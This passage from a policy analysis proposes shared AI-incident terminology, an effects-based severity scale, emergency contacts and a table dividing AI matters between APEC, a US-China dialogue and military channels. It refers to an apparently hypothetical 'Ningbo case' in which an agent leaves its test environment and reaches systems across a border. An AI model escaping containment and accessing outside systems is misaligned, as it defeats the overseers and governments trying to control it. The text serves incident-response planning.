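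Officials need agreed terms in each language for an agent that has left its test environment, for unauthorised access and for containment. The wording affects what they report. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, an incident must require "an urgent large-scale response". A queue of lorries may not require one in the first few hours, so officials could reasonably decide that there was nothing to report.

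A severity scale could avoid that argument if it described effects rather than the model's abilities. Level 1 might mean that a system left its test environment but affected nothing outside it. Level 2 would mean that it reached outside systems in the same economy, and level 3 that it crossed a border. Level 4 would mean a threat to life or essential services, or a failure to stop the spread. The Ningbo case is level 3 as soon as the engineers learn where the agent went, and they can say so without revealing how the agent works. These levels are only an illustration, but specialists could draft something like them from public cases.

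An AI version of APEC's 2006 register of emergency contacts would need an officer on duty, including on weekends, and regular test messages to check that someone reads them.

Organizers could hold a version of the Dalian exercise with American and Chinese officials at the same table, give both sides the same invented facts, and see in an afternoon whether they choose the same severity level.

This would not oblige anyone to send a warning. It would also need the consent of governments that removed the word "AI" from most of their latest texts, so it might have to start in the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council or one of APEC's technical groups.

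### Which channel for which matter

| Matter | Best-suited channel | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident terms, severity scale, contact lists, civilian exercises | APEC | They need no secrets, and third economies may have to act |
| Scams, labels for AI-made content, basic safeguards for downloadable models | APEC | Every member faces the harm, and much of the evidence is public |
| Urgent warnings about a runaway system | AI Dialogue's incident channel | A few named officials can act faster than 21 delegations |
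| Testing and containing advanced models | AI Dialogue | Few countries build them, and the details are sensitive |
| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | AI Dialogue, in a small expert group | Test questions could guide a weapon maker |
| Slowing development | AI Dialogue and the two presidents | It would affect who leads the race |
| AI in weapons and nuclear command | Military and nuclear channels | Only the armed forces can turn a promise into orders |

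Some matters belong in more than one channel. APEC could help its members agree on what a test report should contain, as it did for telephone equipment, while American and Chinese specialists compared the tests themselves in private. Singer's distinction between how testers organise their work and the prompts they use would be a sensible way to divide the work between these channels.

Biological weapons are a less obvious case, because every APEC government fears them and the subject did well in Kimmel's poll. But officials most need to discuss which kinds of question a model should refuse to answer, and discussing that openly would come close to publishing a list of questions useful to someone building a weapon. APEC could still discuss laboratory safety, which Singer says governments need to improve worldwide.

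Military matters have no place in APEC and are poorly suited to a dialogue led by finance officials. Godek and Elmgren would have defence officials handle the military AI issues that arise in the physical world, through the maritime talks and other existing military channels. According to the Concordia AI newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed methods for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command. However, China tends to suspend military channels before others.

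Cyber operations are the hardest matter to place. Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile, state-directed attacks out of the incident channel, which makes sense when everyone recognises the attack. In Ningbo, though, the police cannot tell on Sunday morning whether they are looking at an accident or an attack, and the warning is supposed to help them find out. The rule could work if either government may send a first notice before deciding which it is, and officials later move the case to another channel if it proves to be a hostile state attack.
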